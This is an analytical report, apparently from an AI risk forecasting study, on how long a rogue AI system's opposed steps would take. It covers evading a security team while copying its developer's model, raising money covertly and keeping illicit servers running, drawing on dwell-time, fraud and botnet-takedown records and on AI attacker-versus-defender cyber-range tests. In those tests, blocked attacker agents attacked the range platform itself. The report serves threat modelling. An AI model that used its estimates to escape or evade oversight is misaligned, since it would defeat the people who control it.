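### A record of how long defenders leave attackers alone

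Despite these problems, dwell time is the largest record of how long real defenders take to detect attackers. CISA's advisories cover five organisations, while Sophos's cases for a single year come from 70 countries and other territories. Real intrusions also have no trusted agents, supplied footholds or agreed end date. Estimating how long an opposed step takes requires knowing how quickly defenders detect intruders. Dwell time is direct evidence of this, so it can inform a detection rate if the estimator states the data's biases.

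The distribution of dwell times is useful even without converting it into a rate. In 2025, about 58% of Mandiant's recorded intruders went undetected for more than a week, over four times the 40 hours the network step needs. An intruder working around the clock would have finished in most of the recorded cases, provided that the faster pace did not make them easier to notice. If victims had also immediately stopped as many other intrusions without calling Mandiant, the share would fall to 29%. Including long intrusions that nobody found would raise it.

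Which cases are counted matters more than whether the figure is a median or an average. For theft by a foreign state from a particular AI developer, Mandiant's 122 days for espionage is a better starting point than the 14 days for all intrusions. For a criminal gang attacking a small company that pays for monitoring, Sophos's two days is closer. North Korean IT workers are loosely comparable to an AI agent that already has legitimate access, because both start as trusted insiders. But the workers can avoid attention by doing the job they were hired for, whereas an agent that copies its developer's model has to do something unusual.

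Dwell time needs another adjustment before it can be used in the restart formula, because it ends at detection, while the formula's λ counts evictions. In one of Sophos's cases, an organisation was slow to reset stolen credentials, and the attacker still sent a new wave of phishing emails almost a week after the previous one. An estimator who treated detection as eviction would have underestimated how long that attacker had.

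The intruders in these records were also mostly human. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and Sophos could verify that only one attacker in its cases used generative AI. These records therefore do not show how soon defenders would notice AI agents that work much faster than people.

An estimator can make such limits clear by stating exactly which cases a figure covers. For theft by a foreign state, they could write that half of the espionage intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for at least 122 days, and that this figure excludes intrusions nobody found and those that victims stopped without Mandiant's help.

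## How much time do auditors, police and other authorities cost those they pursue?

Some scenario steps, such as raising money covertly or keeping illicit servers running for months, take place largely outside any one company's network. The opponents there are auditors, hosting companies and police, who usually react much more slowly than a SOC. Records of human fraudsters and cybercriminals give some idea of how long people get away with such activities and how quickly they recover after being stopped. These records almost always give elapsed time and rarely working hours.

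### How long fraud goes undetected

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) publishes the largest collection of fraud durations in its *Report to the Nations*. The latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers. The median fraud had lasted 12 months when it was discovered. A third lasted six months or less, and 5% lasted more than five years.

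A constant detection rate would produce a similar spread of durations. If half of the remaining frauds were detected each year, 50% would last more than one year, 25% more than two, 12.5% more than three and 3% more than five. The actual shares are 44%, 22%, 13% and 5%. If detection ends the fraud at once, a median of 12 months corresponds to a λ of about 0.00008 per hour. That is a tenth of the upper limit on λ for the federal agency where CISA's red team went five months without an eviction.

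The rate depends heavily on the fraudster's position. Executives steal faster than ordinary employees and also go undetected for longer, so the same sum of money can be a hard step for one person and an easy one for another:

| Position | Median duration | Typical loss per month | Time to take $100,000 | Chance of going undetected that long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 8 months | $6,300 | 16 months | 25% |
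| Manager | 14 months | $8,900 | 11 months | 57% |
| Owner or executive | 23 months | $20,700 | 5 months | 86% |

The last two columns assume that each group steals at its typical rate and faces a constant detection rate.

Organisations with stricter controls find fraud sooner. The median fraud lasted 8 months at organisations that carried out surprise audits and 16 months at those that did not. The medians were 10 and 18 months with and without regular management reviews, and 12 and 15 months with and without external audits of the accounts. The controls may not explain all of these gaps. For example, 52% of organisations with at least 100 employees had surprise audits, compared with 16% of smaller ones, and larger organisations differ in many other ways.

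ACFE says that all 18 controls it studied are associated with faster detection, but in its figures the median time to detection is 12 months both with and without employee support programmes. Those programmes are associated with 36% lower losses even though they are not designed to find fraud, so some of the apparent benefit of the other controls may come from how well the organisations are run.

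Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. The most common warning sign was a fraudster living beyond their means, which examiners noted in 39% of cases. An AI system that raised money covertly would not spend it on personal luxuries, so it might be harder to notice in this respect. But it would probably lack an executive's authority to approve its own payments.

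ACFE's published median duration is likely to be too long for detected frauds in general, because ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Larger frauds tend to last longer. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds of up to six months and $1.1 million for those of more than five years. An examiner who had investigated frauds of 3, 8 and 20 months would probably have reported the 20-month one. The examiner also had to have finished the investigation and be reasonably sure who was responsible. The data therefore omit unsolved cases and every fraud that nobody found, so we can't use them to estimate how long those lasted.

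Auditors can also take up fraudsters' time without catching them. In 89% of cases the fraudster tried to hide the scheme, most often by forging paper documents. Hiding the scheme adds to the working time of the step, but the study measures only how many months the fraud lasted.

Detection often ends the fraudster's access permanently, since employers dismissed 68% of perpetrators. They referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals, or about 39% of all cases, led to a conviction. A later fraudster would also face a harder task, because 80% of the organisations changed their controls afterwards. But 6% of perpetrators had already lost a job for fraud, so dismissal doesn't always prevent another attempt.

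### Criminal services after a police action

When police shut down a criminal service, they often publish the date, and security firms watch for its return. This makes it possible to measure recovery times, although the answer depends on what counts as a return:

| Target | Police action | First visible return | Later recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, a botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator's control) | January 2021 | About 10 months | A prominent threat again by early 2022 |
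| LockBit, a ransomware group | February 2024 | 7 days | Fourth-largest group in early 2026, but outside the top ten by that autumn |
| Lumma Stealer, software that steals passwords and other data | May 2025 | A few weeks | Usual level of activity by July 2025 |
| DanaBot, software first used to steal banking details | May 2025 | 6 months | Running on rebuilt infrastructure, size unclear |
| Kimwolf, a botnet | March 2026 | New version already running | Unclear whether the same people run it |

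A criminal group's first visible return can be a misleading measure of how long police set it back. LockBit supplied ransomware to affiliates, the criminals who carried out the attacks. Police from several countries took over its servers on 19 February 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *LockBit bids to save face after NCA takedown*, a new site with five alleged victims appeared a week later. Cisco Talos found that the site also listed victims from before the operation. LockBit therefore needed seven days to put up a website, but it had not yet rebuilt its business.

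In May 2024, the UK National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reported that monthly LockBit attacks in the UK had fallen by 73% and that the number of affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69. The affiliate figures may exaggerate the damage, because the 194 seem to include everyone who had used the service up to February, while the 69 are those active since.

LockBit took much longer to regain its position among ransomware groups. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) notes that it released a new version in September 2025. That December, it claimed more than 110 victims. LeMagIT's *Ransomware : comment LockBit met en scène son retour* (2026) found that only 48 of these were new and that the attacks on them had probably taken place over several months. In the first quarter of 2026, LockBit listed 163 victims and ranked fourth, according to Check Point Research's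 *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026). But Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that LockBit's victim count then fell every quarter and that the group had left the top ten by the third quarter. An estimator could put LockBit's recovery time at a week, 19 months or two years, or conclude that it never fully recovered.

Servers can be replaced in days, so the lasting damage was probably to LockBit's relations with its affiliates, some of whom may never return for fear of arrest. Police arrested at least three affiliates, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and publicly named the group's leader. Two leading criminal forums had also banned him, which Trend Micro believes made it harder for him to reassure affiliates after the operation. Researchers cited by Help Net Security suggest that many affiliates found new partners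 and chose not to come back.

Lumma Stealer recovered more quickly. Police and private companies seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains in May 2025, but the developer said that they could not physically seize its server, which was in a country outside their reach. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* (2025) reports only a slight dip in attacks on the security firm's customers that month, and a return to usual levels in June and July.

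That autumn, someone published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Many customers moved to rival services and activity fell markedly, but it began rising again in the week of 20 October (Trend Micro, 2025). Exposing a few people seems to have hurt Lumma more than losing 2,300 domains, though neither setback lasted long.

It is hard to tell how much of Emotet's ten-month absence was spent rebuilding. The botnet had gone quiet before for no known reason, including in summer 2019. Ukrainian police also detained two people during the 2021 operation, and the others may have spent months lying low. When Emotet reappeared that November, it was small and not yet sending spam. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that it relied on another gang, TrickBot, to infect its first computers. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites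 researchers who also saw the influence of the Conti ransomware group. Without these allies, Emotet might have taken much longer to become a prominent threat again, as the security research group Unit 42 described it. ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) describes a similar gap, and DanaBot's operators could also have spent much more of it waiting than rebuilding.

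Kimwolf's recovery time is arguably negative. In March 2026, US authorities disrupted it and three other botnets, which had together infected at least three million devices, according to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets Behind Record 31.4 Tbps Global DDoS* (2026). Clubic's *Boîtiers Android TV : Kimwolf renaît avec une méthode d'attaque inédite* (2026) reports that a new version had been running since February, so the authorities seized infrastructure that the operators were already abandoning. Canadian police arrested the alleged operator in May. Researchers don't know whether his associates run the new version or another group has taken over the name. If it is another group, the new version doesn't count as a recovery.

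### Recovery across many takedowns

Famous cases are a poor basis for an average, because a criminal service that disappears quietly attracts little attention. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, avoided this problem by following every service that police seized in two waves. These services let customers pay to knock a website or home connection offline by flooding it with traffic. The researchers checked when each one came back, and also measured the time from the registration of its new domain to its return:

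| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from new domain to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |

Of the times in these records, those in the last row are the closest to the reset cost in the restart formula. But they are elapsed times, so they may include sleep and leave out any work the operator did before registering the domain. In the second wave, the services took longer to return even though operators needed less time once they had a domain. Operators therefore probably spent most of the 42 hours on something other than rebuilding, such as waiting to see what the police would do.

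The 19-hour median also leaves out the 23 services that never returned. Including them puts the first wave's median between the two slowest of the 25 that returned. All 11 services in the second wave came back, which makes that wave look less effective, but nine of them had already returned once, and operators who were inclined to quit had mostly done so after the first wave.

For the services that returned, 19 hours offline was less than 1% of the 142 days between the police waves, but their new sites received 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had. The delay to a scenario step is therefore a matter of hours if the step requires only a working server, but much longer if it requires income from the server's customers, which most of these operators had not recovered by the next wave.

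The market as a whole recovered faster than the seized services. The first wave reduced the number of attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but Vu and colleagues found that the effect lasted about six weeks at most. The second wave had no clear effect. Two large services that survived both waves already accounted for over half of the attacks such services reported, and new services soon opened. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) reviews a study of botnets that likewise found most takedowns had little effect on spam after six weeks. The six-week figure therefore applies to a scenario in which an AI system can rent what it needs from any criminal, but not to one in which it depends on its own servers.

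### How the response differs from a SOC's

A SOC may quarantine a computer within minutes, whereas police may need years to act. Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003, ran until 31 August 2026 (Martin, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, 2026). Europol had supported work against it since 2017 (The Brussels Times, *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*, 2026), and the partners held weekly calls in the final weeks. SocksEscort, a network that sold access to infected routers, lasted about 16 years before police closed it in March 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices*, 2026). For Kimwolf, by contrast, only about three months passed between the first public description and the seizure. A step that needs a server for a few weeks could easily finish before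 police have scheduled a takedown.

Enforcement also comes in bursts. Police took large-scale action against attack-for-hire services in December 2018, again four years later, and again less than five months after that. An average rate over the whole period would describe neither gap well.

A burst can also hit many targets on the same day, so spare copies offer less protection than they would against separate evictions. Suppose an operator runs five copies of a service, each with a 10% chance of going offline in a given month. The chance of losing all five in the same month is 1 in 100,000 if the losses are independent, but 1 in 10 if one police operation always takes all five together.

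Police can also make a failure permanent, which the restart formula does not allow for. Suppose an attempt has a 37% chance of finishing before the police act. If only 52% of operators return after each seizure, as in the first wave, the share who ever succeed falls from 100% to 55%, and the step has no completion time for the other 45%.

These percentages reflect human decisions and may not carry over to AI systems. Of the 23 operators who did not return, two openly gave up, offering their source code for sale or looking for freelance work. One message from the operators' channels called the income "risky and unsustainable". Fear of prison would not deter an AI agent in the same way, and arresting one operator does not remove other copies of a program. But the police could freeze the agent's accounts, and any human accomplices would have the same reasons to quit as LockBit's affiliates.

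## How do AI agents' times change when a defender is present?

Nearly all the attackers in these records were human. Researchers time AI agents on simulated networks instead, usually with no defender present. The strongest such result so far comes from Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken in on every run they completed.

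GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a fastest run of 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours. An infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These times are the agents' elapsed hours, not human expert time.

Unlike in some earlier ranges, AISI had not planted a route for the agents to find, so they had to work out for themselves how to gain administrative control of the research computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the protections, which included a dedicated computer for administrators and automated endpoint protection, software that looks for harmful activity on each machine. These barriers and alarms were fixed. There was no SOC, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents, so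 the agents faced no opponent who could evict them.

The range was also easier than AISI intended because a misconfiguration gave the agents extra access to internal systems, Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The agents effectively began from an assumed breach, though without login details, so their times leave out at least part of the work of getting in. The times also exclude data theft, because the agents' goal was only administrative control. An estimator would have to add both to get a time for the network step.

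### What an unwatched result leaves open

Mathur reports that AISI's researchers acknowledge a real attacker would also have to avoid or outpace any security team that was watching. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finds no evidence in the results that a model could evade a capable security operations centre (SOC).

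Haigh also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. The two views are compatible because many companies don't have a capable SOC. For a target like CISA's Organisation A, a run without defenders may be a fair model of a real attack.

After testing Claude Mythos Preview in April, AISI said it wanted to simulate defended networks with endpoint detection and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. RAND has also called for tests with active defenders. Zero Energy has endpoint protection but no real-time incident response. Mathur reports two changes for its next version, stronger network isolation and separate starting positions inside and outside the network, but neither adds a responding team.

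Until someone runs that test, the restart formula gives a rough idea of how much a SOC could change the results. The table assumes that every run takes the median time, that an eviction destroys all progress, and that starting again costs nothing:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without a SOC | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Chance that one attempt succeeds at λ = 0.025 | 68% | 34% |
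| Chance that one attempt succeeds at λ = 0.1 | 21% | 1.4% |
| Expected total time at λ = 0.1 | 37 hours | 698 hours |

The two models look equally capable if we count only successes on the unwatched network. Against a SOC that evicts intruders every ten hours on average, the faster one would be about 15 times as likely to succeed in a single attempt. Estimators should therefore use run times as well as success counts to predict performance against a defender. The spread of times matters too, since a run as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's best would have a 59% chance of succeeding at the same detection rate.

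Cost would not prevent an attack with either model. A successful run cost a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the same hourly cost, the expected totals in the last row would cost about $400 and $7,000, respectively. The greater obstacle is that GPT-6 Astra would lose its access about 70 times before succeeding, and most SOCs would learn something from that many evictions.

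### One guarded machine or all of them

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 as an attacker with and without an AI defender. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, which employs most of the researchers. On two simulated networks, the attacker had 60 minutes to capture flags, markers placed on target machines to prove that someone got in.

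The researchers tried guarding a single machine and guarding every machine. They report these times to the first captured flag:

| Network | Guarded machine | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | Main web server | 29 minutes | 53 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 30 machines | One web server | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 30 machines | One database server | 22 minutes | 26 minutes | 51 minutes |
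| 30 machines | One employee's computer | 22 minutes | 23 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Either | All of them | 29 or 22 minutes | None in 60 minutes | None in 60 minutes |

With no defender on the small network, the attacker took all six flags in about half an hour. When a defender guarded the main web server, the attacker went through a second, identical server and took four flags.

Much of the 9 to 24 minutes that one guard appears to add could be chance. In the sessions in the database row, the attacker never reached the part of the network that held the database server, so a guard there can hardly have slowed it down. Yet the first capture took 51 minutes in one of those sessions, more than twice as long as with no defender. If times vary that much when the defender is irrelevant, one session per arrangement isn't enough to establish a delay of 9 or even 24 minutes.

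The sessions with every machine guarded are censored observations, meaning they ended before any capture. The small network had four such sessions, covering two ways of deploying the defenders and two defender models, and they total four hours. If captures come at a constant rate, four hours without one would still happen 5% of the time even if the first capture took only 80 minutes on average. The result is also consistent with an attacker that could never get in.

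The way the defenders won makes the second reading more likely. A single defender with administrative access to the whole small network closed off the weak points on all six machines within three minutes, long before the attacker usually made its first capture. Because the defender kept the attacker out and had no one to evict, these sessions provide almost no information about the detection rate or the time lost to a reset. They do show that a fast defender can change the task the attacker would have faced unopposed.

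On the larger network, the defenders' firewall rules made every server unreachable. That kept the attacker out, but would also have kept out the company's staff and customers. The researchers scored only the flags, so blocking everyone did not hurt the defenders' score.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues overstate the defenders' effect when they summarise their results as a reduction in attackers' success to between 0 and 55%. In their own figures, the attacker facing one guard on the larger network took 18 to 21 of the 30 flags (60–70%), compared with 20 when nobody was defending.

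### Longer attacks on larger ranges

The same team then used two commercial ranges without a fixed time limit. One imitates a technology company's network. The other, a military exercise, imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker was again Opus 4.6:

| Range | Defender | Session length | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None, first session | 5 h 04 min | 6 of 13 |
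| Enterprise | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 09 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | About 48 h over several sessions | All |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

The main reported result for the enterprise range is that the Opus defender tripled the attacker's time and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. Both figures compare one defended session with the more successful of two undefended attacks. In the less successful one, the attacker took six machines, the same number as in the defended session, because some workstations crashed. In machines taken per hour, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of 5.3 compared with the more successful undefended attack, but only 2.4 compared with the less successful one.

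Some of the delay was probably real, because the Opus defender changed the passwords that the attacker had relied on when no defender was present. The attacker had to find the new ones, and eventually did so in the records of the company's monitoring system, whose factory passwords the defender had not changed. An estimator could count this search as extra working time, though another defender might have secured the monitoring system too and stopped the attack altogether.

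alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with roughly two hours for Opus. But it changed no domain passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took as many machines as it had without opposition. Detecting the attacker six times as fast did not help, because alias2-mini did so little with the information.

On the military range, the Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and had blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours looking for a way around the block, until the researchers ended the session for lack of progress. The defence held for that long, but six hours without progress is not strong evidence that the attacker would have kept failing. An undefended attacker had needed about 48 hours to take the whole range, and one ten-hour session during that time reached only three machines.

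The alias2-mini session on that range is harder to interpret. The defender put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the internal network while the attack took place at the edge. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place. But the attacker had succeeded against the same protections when no defender was present, so either the session was too short or the defender helped stop the attack in some way the researchers did not identify.

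In all the defended sessions on these ranges, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. The researchers call this head start critical on the military range because it let the defender change the firewalls before the first scan arrived. A real company has years to secure its network, but these defenders knew an attack was about to begin, and they had a full map of the network and the administrator passwords for every machine. By contrast, the analysts at CISA's Organisation A couldn't find out who owned a server.

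The attackers also worked under restrictions. When defenders blocked them, some began to attack the platform that ran the range, and the researchers had to forbid it. A real intruder who was blocked could try a supplier or an employee's home computer instead, so the tests may overstate how long a block would keep an intruder out.

### Twenty more runs on the same ranges

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) did 20 more runs on the same two ranges. They instructed Opus 4.6 to imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, and ran each imitation once on each range against each of the two defender models. The attacker had about five and a half hours per run.

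Defenders took from 8 minutes to more than two hours to detect the attacker, and in three runs they never did. As in the earlier tests, detection was not enough to prevent losses. One Opus defender detected the breach within 21 minutes and still lost four machines. In another run, the attacker took control of the whole enterprise network within 84 minutes, and the Opus defender never detected the attack.

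These runs also cast doubt on the threefold delay. Balassone and colleagues report that every enterprise run was decided within two to three hours. In the earlier study, the same attacker model had needed more than four hours on that range without a defender and twelve with one. The software around the models and the attackers' instructions had changed, and the two studies may have stopped timing at different points. Still, the delay did not recur when the test was repeated, so it is a poor basis for a general multiplier.

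The researchers say the network's layout alone determined who won. They count all ten enterprise runs as compromises and all ten military runs as successful defences or stalemates. The military range divides its network into isolated segments, whereas an attacker with a foothold on the enterprise range can move around fairly freely.

The division is less clean than it looks. In one enterprise run, the defender confined the attacker to two firewalls, and the researchers counted this as a win for the attacker. In one military run, the attacker also took two machines, and they counted that as a marginal defence because it happened after the defender's session had ended early. If we count machines instead of wins, the choice of defender mattered a great deal on the enterprise range:

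| Imitated group | Machines lost by Opus 4.6 | Machines lost by alias2-mini |
|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 |

All five attackers took more machines from alias2-mini than from the other defender. If the two defenders were equally good, that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. On this range, an estimator might ignore the defender's quality when predicting whether an intruder gets any access at all, but not when predicting whether the intruder reaches a particular server.

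The ten runs per range also covered only two networks, which differed in passwords as well as layout. The enterprise range had default and reused passwords throughout, while the military range had stronger ones. To separate the effects of layout and passwords, researchers would have to change one while keeping the other the same.

Both studies come largely from Alias Robotics, which supplies alias2-mini to customers, and a company that sells cyber ranges. Both companies have an interest in showing that AI defenders work and that ranges should include them. But the studies report alias2-mini's failures in some detail, including the lockout, so selective reporting seems to me a smaller problem than the low number of runs.

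### Defenders who must keep services running

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports on 23 matches of 15 minutes each, in which two teams of AI agents each defended one machine and attacked the other team's identical one. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The contest platform took points away when a team's services stopped working, which penalized disconnecting everything, a defense that can stop almost any intrusion.

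This gave 46 team results. The defending agent fixed at least one weakness in 25 of them (54.3%). It also kept its services fully available in 11 (23.9%), and it met both conditions and kept the other team out in 7 (15.2%). Attacking agents gained access in 13 cases (28.3%). Defenders therefore succeeded more often than attackers if any fix counts as a successful defence, but less often under either stricter definition.

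Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that AI gives attackers an advantage, since the remaining differences were not statistically significant. But with 46 results, the study could easily have missed a fairly large difference. The two success rates are also not opposites. More than half of the matches were draws, most often because neither team captured anything. The exact percentages are out of date, since Sonnet 4 is far behind the models that attacked Zero Energy. The defenders' problem with availability may persist, though, because defenders still locked themselves out of machines in both 2026 studies.

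Companies have the same problem. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC says that defenders can't use AI agents as freely as attackers do, because the agents could break the systems they protect. The NCSC advises defenders to automate the lowest-risk actions first, which often means that the agent advises a person and doesn't change the system itself. A company that follows this advice would not let an agent rewrite the firewall rules on 30 machines without a person's approval.

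In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take an important system offline can still take an hour. This delay matters less in longer attacks. If a SOC detects intruders at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour, an hour's delay before eviction raises GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of finishing a 15.4-hour attack from 21% to only 24%. But an intruder who needs 20 minutes would finish before the decision even if the SOC noticed them immediately.

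### Attackers who make no effort to hide

In the 20 runs with imitated hacking groups, the defenders usually noticed the attacker because it scanned the network or guessed thousands of passwords. None of the attackers used the usual methods of concealment, although several of the groups they imitated are known for them. The detection times are therefore probably shorter than they would be for a careful attacker. However, one alias2-mini defender never noticed an attacker that made more than 80,000 password guesses.

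Real attacks with AI agents currently look similar. CISA has responded to numerous such incidents at American government agencies and infrastructure companies, and Help Net Security describes the tools as trading stealth for speed. Ireland's cyber security agency expects them to run into decoys for the same reason. If this continues, the agents' speed will shorten the estimated time, and their noise will lengthen it.

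We don't yet know how well agents would do if they tried to stay hidden, because these tests gave them little reason to try. In Zero Energy, no one would read the alerts, so an attacker lost nothing by setting them off. If an alert could end its run, the same model might work more slowly and quietly, or it might fail to recognise which actions were risky. In either case, its unopposed time would be a poor predictor of its time against a defender.

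Published tests of such agents against human defenders seem to be rare. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) puts people in the defender's role, but in a 40-round game on a diagram of six connected points, against a program trained by trial and error with no language model involved. The researchers study how the defenders' choices and response times change during the game, and suggest that one average score can hide such changes. This matters for any test with a human SOC, since people may behave differently in the tenth hour of an attack than in the first. However, the game does not measure how many hours a defender would add to an attack on a real network.

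### Does the unopposed time horizon predict opposed performance?

An agent that fails without a defender will probably fail with one too. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and there is little reason to think a SOC would help it. On the smaller simulated networks, alias2-mini captured nothing even though nobody was defending them. Defenders sometimes help an attacker by accident, as when one left a readable password on a workstation, but that attacker was already capable of getting in.

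Success without a defender is much less informative about how an agent will do against one. Without defenders, Opus 4.6 captured its first flag on the two small networks in less than half an hour, but it captured nothing there when defenders guarded every machine. It needed about four hours for the undefended enterprise range, yet took at least two machines there in all 12 defended runs. Ranking these targets by undefended time would have given the wrong order of difficulty against defenders, because the shorter task became impossible within the time allowed while the longer one usually remained possible.

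The ranking does hold between the enterprise and military ranges. The unopposed attacker took far longer on the military range, which was also the one that withstood attack when defended. Protections such as strong passwords and isolated segments slow an unopposed attacker and also give a defender more time to react. Unopposed and opposed difficulty are therefore probably related, but two ranges are too few to estimate how strongly.

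These tests also can't check the time-horizon formula directly, because their results don't include how long a human expert would take on the same ranges. So we can't tell whether Opus 4.6 did better or worse against defenders than we would expect from its time horizon. A proper test would give the same ranges to timed experts and to several agents, with and without a SOC, and repeat each combination often enough to separate the defender's effect from chance. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of 78%, and most of the defended arrangements here had a single run.

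Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect that AI defenders will keep ranges difficult as models improve, since both sides can use the same models. That is plausible for a range, where researchers can give the defender any powers they like, but less convincing for companies that can't let an agent disconnect their servers. Even in the tests, giving both sides the same model did not make them evenly matched. When Opus 4.6 played both sides, one side won on the enterprise range and the other won on the military range. If the time horizon of the best models doubles again, forecasters can be fairly confident that those models will complete more attacks on unwatched networks. For a network with a capable SOC, the change depends on whether the new models also finish sooner or make less noise, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

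## How can an estimator assign time to an opposed step?

An estimator can still quantify a step that a defender may interrupt, but must give a chance of success as well as an expected time. The restart formula gives both from the unopposed work w, the detection rate λ and the reset time r. Most of the effort goes into finding plausible values for these three inputs.

### Choosing the inputs

The estimator should describe the defender first, because every other input depends on it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can reliably interpret a test of a model's dangerous capabilities without knowing which attacker the testers had in mind. It describes attackers by six attributes, including skill, money and how long they will keep trying. A comparable description of a defender might include whether the SOC works at night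 and whether its analysts can isolate a machine without permission, details that a label like "a large company" leaves out.

An estimator can find the unopposed work, w, by timing outsiders or by using a cyber range and adjusting for what it leaves out. The Zero Energy range, for example, had no cloud services or real users, and Help Net Security notes that a Windows feature protecting stored credentials was off. Real users could give an attacker more ways in, while the credential protection would probably slow the attacker down. Since such differences can shorten or lengthen the work, w should be an interval.

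The best source for a single organisation's detection rate is a long exercise that its SOC doesn't know about. CISA (2024) designed its SILENTSHIELD exercises partly to measure how long an intruder could stay on a particular network. The rate is the number of evictions divided by the hours of access. If there are no evictions, three divided by the hours of access gives a 95% upper limit on the rate, assuming the rate is constant.

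Without such an exercise, the estimator can convert a published median dwell time, M, although the cases missing from the record bias it:

λ = ln 2 / M ≈ 0.693 / M

M and w must be in the same units. If an intruder works eight hours every day, a median of 14 days is 112 working hours, so λ is about 0.0062 per working hour.

The reset cost, r, covers only hours of work. If an evicted intruder waits a month for the SOC to relax, that month counts towards the deadline but not towards r. The estimator also has to decide what progress the intruder keeps after eviction. Starks reports that neither organisation in CISA's 2026 exercises had a process for revoking stolen access tokens, which keep a user signed in without a password. An intruder could therefore lose a workstation but keep access to a cloud account.

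Finally, the step needs a deadline. It might come from the scenario, such as the date when the company deletes the data, or from the attacker's patience. The taxonomy's tiers for patience run from under 24 hours to more than six months. Sixty hours of work at eight hours a day takes seven and a half days, so an attacker who gives up after a week will fail even if nobody is watching.

### A 60-hour example

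As an illustration, suppose a step needs 60 hours of unopposed work, and an evicted intruder needs 80 hours to get back to the starting point. The intruder works eight hours every day. The defender detects intruders at a constant rate and evicts them immediately, and an evicted intruder loses all progress. The first two medians are Mandiant's figures for espionage and for all intrusions in 2025, and the third is the middle of the three quarantine times at CISA's Organisation B.

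| Median time to detection | Chance of finishing without an eviction | Expected evictions | Expected total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 days | 96% | 0.04 | 65 hours |
| 14 days | 69% | 0.45 | 109 hours |
| 10 minutes | Practically zero | – | No usable figure |

With a median detection time of 10 minutes, staying undetected for 60 hours is as unlikely as tossing 360 heads in a row. The formula still produces an expected time, but it is too long to be meaningful. The estimator should write "practically impossible at this detection rate" and ask whether the attacker has another route.

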